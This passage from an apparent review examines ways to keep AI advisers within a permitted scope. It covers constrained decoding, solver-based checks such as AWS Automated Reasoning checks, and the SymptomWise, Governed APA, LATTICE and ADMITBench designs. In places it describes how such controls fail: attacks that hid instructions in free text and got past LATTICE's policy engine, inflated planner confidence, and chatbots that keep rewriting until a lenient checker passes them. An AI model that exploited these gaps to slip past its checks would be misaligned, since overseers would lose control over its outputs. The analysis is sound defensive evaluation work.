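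Some of the gains did come from better answers. On the last-letter task, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then gave the answer as "oya". A mask that required exactly four letters produced "oyaa". Such masks improved scores by up to 17.4 percentage points. Dictating how the model reasons was less reliable. Making it begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points.

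*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reports a less favourable result. When a model had to review its own work in a fixed structure, accuracy fell from 50% to 38%, with 23 answers getting worse and 11 getting better. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a given prompt and reasoning, masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer. The probability of the correct string under masking is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along the way. Each Z is at most 1, so the division cannot lower the probability. The proof compares masking only with unconstrained output, so discarding and retrying can still do better. In the "Aa" and "Bb" example, if "Bb" is correct, masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, while discarding and retrying raises it to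 91%.

It also assumes that the mask permits the correct answer. That is reasonable for a format, but a scope may exclude the best answer on purpose, as the hospital group's scope does with ibuprofen. Studies of formatting therefore cannot show what an adviser loses by staying within its scope.

In a smaller experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, four models labelled film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Limiting them to those two words did not reduce accuracy. When the mask banned both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" or "Bad", while the prompt still asked for the original labels, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The prompt for an adviser limited to a menu should therefore list exactly the options that the mask allows.

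### Reasoning freely and constraining the answer

A common compromise is to let the model reason in ordinary prose and constrain only its final answer. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model answered in prose and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. In the second, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11.

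The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers as *Constrained Decoding*, avoids this by switching masking on partway through a single answer. The model writes freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and the decoder then enforces the format. The switch adds only 5 to 20 tokens. Masking can start too early if the model might write the trigger in the middle of its reasoning, so the researchers used the token that normally ends an answer.

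The medicines adviser's model could reason in this way before picking a numbered option, as long as the system never shows the father the reasoning.

The model's reasoning may lead to a recommendation that isn't on the numbered menu. The menu could include "none of these", which the system would turn into the referral to a pharmacist. The father would get a permitted answer, and the hospital group would have a record of cases its list doesn't cover.

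### SymptomWise: diagnoses from an expert list

In *SymptomWise*, Henry, Byrne and colleagues (2026) take the choice away from the language model altogether. Their system suggests diagnoses from a description of a patient's symptoms. Medical experts maintain a list, called the codex, of diseases and their associated symptoms.

The language model first picks out the symptoms in the user's text. The system matches them to the codex by similarity of meaning, so that different descriptions of the same symptom lead to the same entry. A deterministic program then compares the confirmed and absent symptoms with each disease and produces a ranked list. A symptom's weight depends on the disease. A headache, for example, may be typical of one disease but barely help to identify another. The exact calculation is a trade secret. A language model may then explain the ranking to the user.

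The ranked list has safety dominance because the program can output only diseases in the codex, whatever the language model does. But S(x) is the same for every patient, as it would be if ACAS Xu permitted all five advisories in every situation. The list's usefulness therefore depends on the ranking, which depends on what the language model extracts from the text.

The system may add errors because it records each symptom as either present or absent, with no value for one that nobody mentioned. If it records an unmentioned symptom as absent, that may count against a disease the patient has. The medicines adviser's record avoids this with an "unknown" value for every field.

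Henry and colleagues tested SymptomWise on 42 difficult written cases in child neurology. Four practising paediatric neurologists reviewed the cases, and their consensus served as the correct diagnosis.

| Position of the consensus diagnosis | Cases | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 of 42 | 71% (55–84%) |
| In the top three | 34 of 42 | 81% (66–91%) |
| In the top five | 37 of 42 | 88% (74–96%) |

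These results are promising but preliminary, as Henry and colleagues acknowledge. Experts wrote the cases rather than taking them from clinics, and the specialists' consensus may have been wrong. The test did not include a language model working alone for comparison, so it cannot show whether the codex improved the diagnoses. It also does not show why the correct diagnosis was not among the top five in five cases. The language model may have misread the symptoms, the codex may have lacked the disease, or the program may have ranked it too low.

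In at least one case, the system labelled a normal pattern as a disease, which Henry and colleagues attribute to the system's focus on diseases. A closed list needs an entry for "nothing is wrong" or "none of these", or the system has to choose a wrong answer whenever the right one is missing.

The optional explanation is the weakest part of the design. Henry and colleagues say that the language model is limited to the diagnoses on the ranked list, but they don't explain what enforces this limit or report any test of it. If only a prompt enforces it, the explanation can go outside the permitted scope, as any answer from a prompt-only system can.

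Masking could limit which disease names the model writes, much as Zhang and colleagues limit the names in a program. It would not stop the model from describing an unlisted disease without naming it, recommending a drug, or telling a parent that a serious condition usually passes without treatment. Preventing these would require an output check that can judge what the text means.

A template would be safer and would not need a language model to write the explanation. The system already knows which symptoms it matched and which diseases it ranked highest, so it could insert them into a sentence such as "Migraine is first on the list because you reported headache and vomiting." Every word would come from the codex or from text the experts had approved.

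## Automated Reasoning checks: testing written advice against formal rules

Checking free-text output requires working out what the text means. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that attempts this. It compares a chatbot's answer with an organisation's written policy, such as an airline's refund terms or an employer's leave rules. AWS made it generally available in August 2025.

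The service relies on a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Any verdict a solver reaches is backed by a proof, so it looks like a good candidate for a sound verifier. But a solver can't process English, so language models have to translate the answer into logic first.

### One leave request, step by step

The organisation begins by uploading its policy document. A language model picks out the rules and writes them in a formal language. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example from an employee handbook:

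full-time and more than 12 months' service ⇒ eligible for parental leave.

The rule has three variables: whether the employee is full-time, how many months she has worked, and whether she is eligible. Each has a plain-English description, which AWS calls the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description is only "How long the employee has worked", the translator may misinterpret "2 years". A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months.

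Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that she is full-time and has been employed for 18 months, then asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot drafts the answer "Yes, you are eligible."

Several language models each translate the exchange into premises (she is full-time and has worked 18 months) and a claim (she is eligible). The solver then searches for a situation in which the rules and premises are true but the claim is false. There isn't one, so the claim is proved, and the service returns VALID with the rule that supports it.

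| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The claim must be true |
| INVALID | The claim must be false |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagree about the meaning |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some of the text matches no variable |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the rules exceed what the service can process |

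According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns its findings without blocking the answer, and the customer's application determines what happens next. A strict output check would deliver the answer only if the result is VALID and send the fallback otherwise. AWS's advice is looser, and one of its suggestions for a SATISFIABLE result is to deliver the answer with a caveat that it may be incomplete.

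That could let a wrong answer through. Suppose the employee has worked for only three months and the chatbot still says she is eligible. The rule above applies only to people with more than 12 months' service, so it doesn't make her ineligible. If it is the only rule, the result is SATISFIABLE, not INVALID. Before the solver can reject the answer, the employer has to add a rule that nobody else is eligible, which people reading the handbook would take for granted.

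### What the solver can catch

AWS researchers describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) and in a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues. One of their examples is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at 60 cents per dollar to cover up to half the fee, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies at the end.

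In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't visit in the low season. She would pay $35.75 without credits, but she could get in for $35.34 by buying $15 of credits for $9. Two Claude models that the researchers asked to check the answer agreed with the chatbot. The solver found the cheaper option, and the service returned SATISFIABLE with this case as a counterexample.

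The solver also finds conflicts between rules. Anything follows from a contradiction, so two conflicting rules could let the solver prove any answer about the cases they cover. The service therefore tests for contradictions before it returns VALID.

An and colleagues found such a conflict in their translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later lists exceptions, including passengers the airline denied boarding. The language model had turned both parts into absolute rules. When a test answer correctly promised a refund to a passenger denied boarding, the service returned IMPOSSIBLE and identified the two conflicting rules. A person could then add the missing exception.

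### What the translation can lose

According to AWS's documentation, the translation "may contain errors", and the solver's verdict is correct only if the translation is. To reduce errors, three language models translate the text separately, and a solver compares their versions. By default, all three must agree. This catches a mistake that one model makes, but not one that all three share.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a different test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A language model translates a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a formal tool compares the two logical versions. A mismatch reveals a problem, but a match is weaker evidence that the translation is correct. If the first translation drops "in 24 hours" from a dose limit, the later ones will probably lack it too, and the two logical versions will match.

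Text that doesn't get translated is a more serious problem for an adviser with a limited scope, because a VALID result covers only the parts of an answer that match the policy's variables. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late on the strength of a forged doctor's note. The service might return VALID if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

Suppose the medicines adviser drafts "Give 7.5 mL of acetaminophen, and ibuprofen in between", and its policy has variables only for acetaminophen. The solver can confirm the acetaminophen dose, but the ibuprofen advice never reaches it. The service should report the untranslated text in a separate NO_TRANSLATIONS finding. But AWS determines the overall verdict from a ranking of results that omits this finding, so an application that reads only the verdict might send the whole answer.

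The hospital group could block every answer that contains an untranslated claim, but it would still depend on language models to notice the claim. AWS says Automated Reasoning checks don't detect off-topic answers or protect against planted instructions, and it recommends other filters for both. The checks test whether an answer is right about the subjects in the policy, but a permitted scope also has to exclude other subjects.

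### What "99%" measures

AWS advertises a high success rate in the title of its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) write in *Prove It, Part 1*, a promotional article for start-ups, that when an automated reasoning system labels an output valid, "There is no confidence interval." That describes the solver fairly, but the service as a whole makes errors, which AWS's own researchers have measured.

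An and colleagues used a public set of questions about policy documents. Many of the answers depend on conditions. They created bad answers by removing a condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions, and added 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer. The resulting test set had 377 correct cases and 186 bad ones. They ran each case three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

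The service passed a bad answer in 10 of these decisions. The researchers define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not false passes, which gives

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

Strictly, a sound verifier never passes a bad answer. The researchers' measure also depends on the share of bad answers in the test. If only 0.5% of answers were bad, a check that passed everything would score 99.5%. The false-pass rate is more useful here. The service passed 10 of 558 bad answers, or 1.8%.

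It also confirmed only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Overall, 42.4% of its decisions were right. The advertised 99% may come from another test or measure, so these results don't necessarily contradict it, but a customer could easily misunderstand that figure.

| Verifier | Bad answers passed | Correct answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| LINC, an earlier solver-based method | 0.2% | 6.6% |
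| Automated Reasoning checks, three translators | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translator | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language-model judges, all agreeing | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |

With one translator, the solver-based check passed 27 bad answers, only slightly fewer than the 30 that three language-model judges passed, and it confirmed fewer correct ones. Requiring three translators to agree reduced the false passes to 10 but also cut the number of confirmed answers by almost half. This suggests that an exact solver adds little when the translation it receives is unreliable. Some errors may also have come from the rules, which language models had written and nobody had reviewed.

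An and colleagues argue that an unconfirmed answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot, while a wrong approval causes harm. That is reasonable for a refund desk with staff on hand. A night service for parents would be much less useful if it sent about 85% of its good answers to a pharmacist. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and the application can't show the answer as the model writes it.

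The researchers acknowledge that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. The 1.8% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a working service.

### Reviewing the rules and rewriting the answers

Human review of the rules improved the results for Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test cases, the number of bad answers wrongly passed fell from 2 to 0 out of 18, and the number of correct answers confirmed rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The review took several hours, partly because the policy was ambiguous. For example, it offers a refund after a five-hour delay without making clear whether passengers who still travelled qualify.

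These results are encouraging, but the test was small. A verifier that passed 15% of bad answers would still have about a 5% chance of passing none of 18. The researchers also held back only about a third of the cases during the review.

The service can also return its findings to the chatbot so that the chatbot can revise its answer. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. Many of the original answers had left out a condition, and the solver's counterexamples showed the chatbot what was missing. But the same service judged the new answers, so the 46% includes any that it wrongly marked VALID.

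The 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer are a better test. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, Automated Reasoning checks had passed an answer to 1 of them. A panel of three language-model judges passed answers to 9, and three other methods passed answers to all 14. A chatbot that keeps rewriting will eventually get an answer past a lenient checker, so strictness matters more when the chatbot can retry.

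### Testing the rules themselves

A solver is more dependable when it checks rules that are already in a formal language. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, uses a solver to find faults in the kind of clinical rules that might govern an AI system, but it doesn't test the system's written answers.

The researchers generated 832 synthetic rule sets and planted a safety violation in 612 of them. Some violations occurred within a single visit, such as when a rule re-enabled a drug that a safety rule had excluded. Others appeared only over several visits, such as when a patient's unmet social need disappeared from the record before anyone had dealt with it. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the rule sets, and the automated methods reviewed all 832.

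| Method | Planted violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 of 612 | 0 of 220 |
| Leading commercial language model as judge | 612 of 612 | 0 of 220 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as judge | 602 of 612 | 11 of 220 |
| 1,000 random tests per rule set | 569 of 612 | 0 of 220 |
| Physicians, by majority vote | 16 of 20 | 1 of 10 |

The solver's perfect score is less surprising because the researchers had made each rule set small enough for a program to establish the right answer by checking every case. The leading language model scored equally well, although it took 5.9 seconds per rule set and the solver took 3 milliseconds. The more important difference is that when the solver finds no fault, it can prove that no case breaks the rule, or report that it couldn't determine this. The language model gives no proof, so the only reason to trust it when it finds no fault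 is its record on other rule sets.

The physicians found every violation that involved up to three conditions, but only one of the four that required six conditions at once. The hospital group's clinical board would still benefit from checking the medicines adviser's rules line by line, but it could easily miss faults that arise from several rules together.

The preprint also tests published guidelines. One says that a feverish infant with a high neutrophil count (a blood marker of possible infection) should not be discharged. The researchers proved that a faithful translation of the guideline follows this rule for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results. They then left the neutrophil count out of the discharge rule, and the solver found a case in which a 22-day-old with a high count would be discharged.

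The solver could detect the omission because the researchers had stated the safety requirement separately. If they had left the neutrophil count out of both the rule and the requirement, the proof would have succeeded. The preprint therefore calls its guarantee conditional on the specification. For the medicines adviser, a solver could prove that no record with four doses allows a fifth, but only the board can decide whether four is the right limit.

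### Rules that need judgement

Some rules have no exact test. AWS itself tells financial firms that automated reasoning "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment". Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the firm met the deadline, but a person has to judge whether a conflict is material.

Language models have difficulty telling which rules a fixed check can settle. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) split rules into single conditions and asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to sort them this way. Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance.

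No model reliably identified the conditions that require judgement. GPT-4o wrongly classed only 1% of them as checkable in the regulatory text, but 71% in the rules for a working AI agent. All four models made this mistake more often on the agent's rules. Rhodes attributes this to wording that looks mechanical, such as references to data fields. The mistake is dangerous because a system that treats "material" as a simple check may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will review it.

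The 71% figure should be treated with caution because the agent's rules contained only 24 judgement conditions and a language model assigned the reference labels. The disagreement between models doesn't depend on those labels.

Agreement between models doesn't solve the problem either. When all four models called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% on the agent's rules. Rhodes therefore proposes testing the check, which must use data that the agent can't alter. The result must change when that data changes, and must stay the same when the record is only reworded.

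The hospital group's board can sort its short list of rules by hand. But if it uploads a policy to Automated Reasoning checks, a language model selects which statements to turn into logic. Suppose the board writes that a child who "seems seriously unwell" needs emergency care. The model might create a true-or-false variable called "seriously unwell". The solver would apply the rule correctly, but a language model would still need to infer from the parent's message whether the variable is true.

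The alternative to formal rules is to give a guard model the policy in plain English. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading language models and five guard models on 1,000 conversations. The models had to list exactly the rules that each conversation broke, and GPT-5.5 did best.

| Type of policy | GPT-5.5 found exactly the right rules |
|---|---|
| Each rule stands alone | 54.0% |
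| Rules have exceptions and extra conditions | 35.3% |
| The same rules use invented concepts | 12.9% |

A guard that finds four of five broken rules counts as wrong in these figures, even though it would still block the answer, so the figures are not false-pass rates. The policies average about 20 rules, so a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about 54% of the time.

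The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is more relevant, since real policies contain many exceptions. An exception also caused the error in the formal version of Ryanair's policy. A person can correct that formal rule once and reuse it, whereas a guard model has to work out the exception again in every conversation.

### Where the guarantee holds

*Position* (2026), a paper on combining language models with formal verification, argues that a sound solver still provides a sound check when its input comes from a language model, because the solver certifies every step it accepts. This works in mathematics, where the formal proof is the product. But a medicines adviser gives the parent written advice, and if that advice is mistranslated into formal logic, the solver certifies a statement that differs from what the parent reads.

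A template would solve this problem, as it would for SymptomWise's explanations. Once the solver approves a dose of 7.5 mL, the system can discard the model's draft and put the number into a sentence the board has written. AWS already uses templates to show reviewers the formal rules in English, because a language model might introduce errors.

AWS's newer product, Greenlight, also avoids free text. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview, released in December, that checks an AI agent's tool calls and blocks any that break approved policies. A tool call, such as an instruction to refund $200 to a particular customer, already has named fields, so the solver can use it without a language model interpreting it first.

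In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, claims that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". This claim is more plausible for a refund amount than for a paragraph of advice, but a language model still drafts the rules, and people can approve a bad rule. A tool call that sends an email also contains free text.

For the medicines adviser, the strength of the check depends on both the rule and the form of the output.

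| Rule | What the check reads | What the check provides |
|---|---|---|
| The dose must match the child's weight band | A number in a dose field | A guarantee, given the recorded weight |
| No more than four doses in 24 hours | The dose count in the record | A guarantee, given the recorded count |
| The answer must not recommend ibuprofen | A freely written paragraph | A statistical filter |
| A child who seems seriously unwell needs emergency care | The parent's description | A statistical filter |

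The ibuprofen rule is as precise as the dose rule, and is hard to enforce only because the advice is free text. If the model filled in a field for the recommended medicine, and the system built the message from that field, an exact check could enforce the rule. Changing the output format would not help with "seriously unwell". The board would have to replace that phrase with specific warning signs, and the check would then miss any sign the board left out.

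## Governed APA, LATTICE and ADMITBench: policy limits on business and plant decisions

A program can test exactly whether a system's output is in scope if that output is a record with named fields. Three designs from 2026 apply this to decisions in offices and industrial plants. Governed APA sets a minimum level of caution for each case, LATTICE allows or withholds the actions an AI agent proposes, and ADMITBench grades advice to plant operators.

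### A minimum level of escalation

When a company hires someone, it has to create accounts, assign licences and decide how closely to check the new employee's access. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) studies how a contact-centre company could leave some of these decisions to a language model. Agentic process automation (APA) means using language-model agents to run office workflows.

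For each new employee, the model picks one of three compliance levels, listed here from least to most cautious: standard, enhanced and human approval. At the human approval level, the system withholds sensitive access until a person signs off. The company's policy sets a minimum level for each case.

| New employee | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Has high data access and is a manager, executive or contractor | Human approval |
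| Has high data access or is a contractor, but is not in the row above | Enhanced |
| Anyone else | Standard |

Let r(x) be the minimum for case x, and let m be the level the model picks. The system delivers the more cautious of the two:

D(x, m) = max(m, r(x)).

If the model returns anything other than one of the three levels with a confidence score and a reason, the system uses a fallback level. The system computes this level from the same policy, so it is never below r(x) either. S(x) therefore contains every level from r(x) upwards, and the system has safety dominance for this decision.

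In one of the paper's examples, a new supervisor is a contractor with high data access, so the minimum is human approval. The model proposed "enhanced", and the system raised this to human approval. If the new employee were instead a permanent back-office worker with low data access, the minimum would be "standard". The same proposal of "enhanced" would then stand, because the rule can raise a level but never lower one.

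### Whether the model sees the minimum

The system corrects the model's output afterwards. It computes r(x) before calling the model but leaves it out of the prompt. The prompt contains the three levels, the employee's data and general guidance, such as to prefer cautious levels when someone has elevated data access.

Raising a level to the minimum is a form of projection. Projection works better here than with medical advice because the levels are ordered and the nearest permitted one is always clear.

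Pacella and colleagues could have obtained the same guarantee by removing the levels below r(x) from the model's list beforehand. Correcting the model's choice afterwards lets the company measure how often the model is too lenient, because the log records the level it originally chose. But the log also contains the model's reason for the rejected level. In one test without the minimum, the model's reason for choosing "enhanced" was that it added controls "without requiring further human approval". A reviewer would be confused to see that reason beside a level corrected to human approval.

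Minimum-escalation rules are also easy to combine, because the system uses the highest minimum when several apply. Each rule removes levels only from the bottom of the list, so human approval always remains and S(x) is never empty. The clinical board's rules for the medicines adviser did not guarantee that an option would remain.

The board could use a minimum for warning signs, with the order "rest and fluids", "pharmacist", "emergency care". A dose of acetaminophen has no natural place in that order, because giving one is not consistently more or less cautious than seeing a pharmacist. The board would still need a separate rule to decide when a dose is allowed.

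### What the onboarding experiment found

Pacella and colleagues tested the system on 166 synthetic employee profiles, which the contact-centre company supplied and judged realistic. The policy required human approval for 43 of them. The two models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, are small enough to run on a laptop.

| System | Required approvals requested | Unnecessary approvals requested |
|---|---|---|
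| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| Qwen2.5 with the minimum | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 of 123 |
| Llama 3.1 with the minimum | 43 of 43 | 8 of 123 |

Qwen2.5 alone chose "enhanced" for all 43 sensitive profiles, one level too low. It was still 74% accurate on whether a case needed approval, because the other 123 profiles didn't need it. Llama 3.1 requested approval too often. The minimum cannot correct this, so the drop from 10 unnecessary approvals to 8 probably reflects variation between runs.

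The same policy supplied both the minimum and the correct answers, so the perfect scores with the minimum follow from the design, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge.

The results for the models alone are more informative, but they don't show that either model ignores instructions. The prompt never stated the approval rule, so Qwen2.5 only failed to guess it. Pacella and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely on prompts for compliance, but they did not test a prompt that contained the policy. Benchmarks such as IH-Benchmark support their conclusion better, because models in them sometimes broke rules stated in the prompt.

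It is also unclear how much the model adds. In one run with the minimum, the system raised 143 of Qwen2.5's 166 proposals, 43 to human approval and 100 from "standard" to "enhanced". A short program that applied the policy directly requested exactly the same 43 approvals. Pacella and colleagues agree that a fixed rule would be enough for this decision, but argue that the model is useful where policy leaves a choice open. One such choice was the employee's role profile, which had no minimum. Qwen2.5 agreed with the rule-based choice only about half the time, and gave the same answer in all three runs for 79% of employees.

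### LATTICE: separating planning, execution and governance

*LATTICE* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes an architecture for AI agents whose actions could cause serious harm. Its reference implementation, AEGIS, is for authorised attacks on computer systems to test their security.

LATTICE divides the work so that no component can approve its own proposals. A planning agent proposes an action but cannot use tools or change the policy. A governance agent, which is a deterministic program, compares the proposal with the organisation's policy but cannot plan or act. An execution agent carries out approved actions. A fourth component handles messages between groups of agents.

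The governance agent can allow a proposal (ALLOW), block it (BLOCK) or send it to a person (ESCALATE). Before an action takes effect, a gate checks that it is identical to the one the governance agent approved. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one action and then carrying out another. The guarantee does not hold if the execution agent can reach its tools without going through the gate.

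Calboreanu also wrote a policy for switching work at an electricity substation and tried it on three proposals.

| Proposal | Planner's confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open a breaker, with every prerequisite met | 0.95 | ALLOW |
| Change a protection setting, which is irreversible under the policy | 0.76 | ESCALATE |
| Work on a different substation | 0.92 | BLOCK |

An ALLOW requires high confidence as well as compliance with the rules. Language models are often overconfident, so the governance agent calculates a ceiling, c<sub>cap</sub>, from facts such as whether the action is reversible and what privileges it needs. It then uses

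c = min(c<sub>planner</sub>, c<sub>cap</sub>).

Suppose automatic approval requires a confidence of 0.85 and the ceiling for an irreversible action is 0.6. The action then goes to a person even if the planner reports 0.99. In a stress test that Calboreanu constructed, the system with the ceiling automatically allowed no high-consequence actions. Without the ceiling, it allowed 57% of them when the planner's reported confidence was honest and 71% when it was inflated.

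### What a false-allow rate of zero shows

Calboreanu tested whether AEGIS stays safe whichever model does the planning. The test used 4,000 trajectories (records of what an agent planned to do), with 1,000 generated by each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini and Grok-4. A fixed set of rules, separate from AEGIS, labelled the unsafe actions. The false-allow rate is the share of unsafe actions that a system allows without asking a person.

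| System | False-allow rate |
|---|---|
| No governance | 1.0 with every planner |
| Confidence threshold only | 0.03 to 0.998, depending on the planner |
| AEGIS | 0 with every planner |

The confidence threshold, a check based on the planner's own confidence, stopped nearly all unsafe actions with one planner and almost none with another. An organisation that relied on such a check could lose most of its protection by switching models.

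The zero for AEGIS is much weaker evidence, because AEGIS allowed no actions automatically, safe or unsafe. Its policy required a specific field confirming that isolation had been verified, but the planners described their prerequisites in ordinary prose. AEGIS escalated nearly every action because that field was missing, even with a planner whose median confidence was 0.94, above the required 0.85.

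A program that escalated everything would also have scored zero with all four planners. The test therefore shows that AEGIS responds safely to a missing field, but not that it can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Calboreanu acknowledges that the result is not evidence of selective accuracy.

The comparison with the confidence threshold is also uneven. If the threshold were set above 1, the threshold system would also allow nothing and so match AEGIS. A fairer test would adjust both systems until they allowed the same share of safe actions, then compare how many unsafe actions each allowed.

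The same problem could easily arise in the medicines adviser. Suppose S(x) included a dose only if a field showed that the child was taking no other product with acetaminophen, but the model always put this information in a comment instead. The adviser would then never recommend any dose, whether safe or excessive.

The labels in the AEGIS test also have weaknesses. The labelling rules and AEGIS use the same kinds of structured field, so both would miss a danger that no field described. Language models that assessed the same trajectories agreed with the labels only 24% to 46% of the time, mostly because they were more lenient. On the cases where the models and the rules agreed, neither AEGIS nor the confidence threshold allowed anything unsafe, so the planned statistical test could not distinguish between them.

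In a separate test with 176 attacks, the policy engine stopped all 142 that used structured fields. It missed the other 34, which hid instructions in free text. LATTICE relies on an earlier filter to catch such attacks.

A live test provides better evidence that the engine can approve safe work. The engine controlled 10,000 real computer operations, such as writing files in a restricted folder. It allowed 6,000, none of which were unsafe, and withheld 4,000. But Calboreanu chose the operations and derived the expected verdicts from the policy, so the test shows that the engine follows its rules but doesn't establish whether they suit an agent's real plans.

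The missing field points to another weakness. In the 4,000-trajectory test, the planners were expected to supply it. If they had used the right format, AEGIS would apparently have accepted their claim that isolation had been verified. This doesn't meet Rhodes's proposed condition that a check must use data the agent can't alter. The confirmation should come from a separate source, such as a sensor on the equipment.

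### ADMITBench: authority levels and gates for plant advice

An AI system can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong response. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the recommended action separately from the diagnosis. Its software compares a structured record of the advice with a plant profile, in which engineers have set out the plant's procedures, hazards and limits.

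The permitted advice depends on how much authority the system has.

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| A0, advisory | Explain the situation, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest escalation |
| A1, supervised | Propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve |
| A2, constrained autonomous | Propose actions from a fixed set, within a fixed operating range |

Authority can narrow during an incident, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but a model's assessment that the situation calls for stronger action can't widen it.

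The record then has to pass five gates, T0 to T4. Suppose a high-temperature alarm goes off on a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a typical cause, in which fouling makes the cooling less effective and the control system gradually opens the cooling valve to compensate until it is fully open. The plant then has to reduce the flow of material into the reactor, which reduces the heat generated but also lowers production.

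An advisory system with A1 authority recommends cutting the inlet flow by 20% and asks the operator to approve the change.

| Gate | What it covers | The recommendation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record | Every required field is complete and matches the plant profile |
| T1 | The evidence | It relies on current readings from trusted sensors |
| T2 | The hazard | It recognises that the reactor is losing cooling capacity |
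| T3 | Authority and procedure | A1 covers this change, and the required preliminary checks are complete |
| T4 | The physical consequences | The predicted temperature stays within limits for the period set in the profile |

Small changes to the case would make the recommendation fail. If the system had only A0 authority, an instruction to change the flow would fail at T3, and the system should refer the problem to someone with more authority. ADMITBench's second profile, for a distillation column, contains a case like this. If a 20% cut were too small and the predicted temperature crossed its limit after 40 minutes, the recommendation would fail at T4. The advisory system could not avoid that failure by requesting a 30-minute simulation, because the plant profile or the evaluator sets the simulation's length.

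If the temperature sensor were unreliable, the right advice might be to check the reading before changing anything. ADMITBench accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid recommendations when the profile calls for them, so a system can pass without proposing a correction.

T5 takes the recommendations that pass all five gates and ranks them by usefulness. If cuts of 20% and 40% would both keep the reactor safe, the smaller cut might rank higher because it loses less production. T6 records the information a reviewer needs to reproduce the verdict.

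### Why strength elsewhere cannot offset a failed gate

Let s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>5</sub> be a recommendation's scores from 0 to 1 for T1 to T5. If it passes every gate from T0 to T4, its overall score is

A = 0.15s<sub>1</sub> + 0.15s<sub>2</sub> + 0.20s<sub>3</sub> + 0.30s<sub>4</sub> + 0.20s<sub>5</sub>.

If it fails any of those gates, it gets no overall score. Misra and colleagues call this rule non-compensatory.

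An ordinary weighted average would give 0.80 to a recommendation that exceeds the system's authority, so that s<sub>3</sub> is 0, but scores 1 on everything else. That would rank it above an acceptable recommendation with 0.70 in every category. Under the non-compensatory rule, only the acceptable recommendation gets a score. Safety dominance has the same all-or-nothing form.

Withholding a score from failed recommendations, instead of giving them zero, keeps them out of the ranking but can make averages misleading. A system that failed 99 cases out of 100 and scored 0.95 on the other would average 0.95. Misra and colleagues therefore treat the overall score as secondary and recommend reporting how many records fail at each gate.

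The ADMITBench paper presents the method, the software and two plant profiles, both from the same project, but reports no results for any model. A trial on a larger simulated chemical plant is still only planned. A plant owner therefore cannot yet learn from ADMITBench how often language models diagnose a fault correctly but recommend an unacceptable action.

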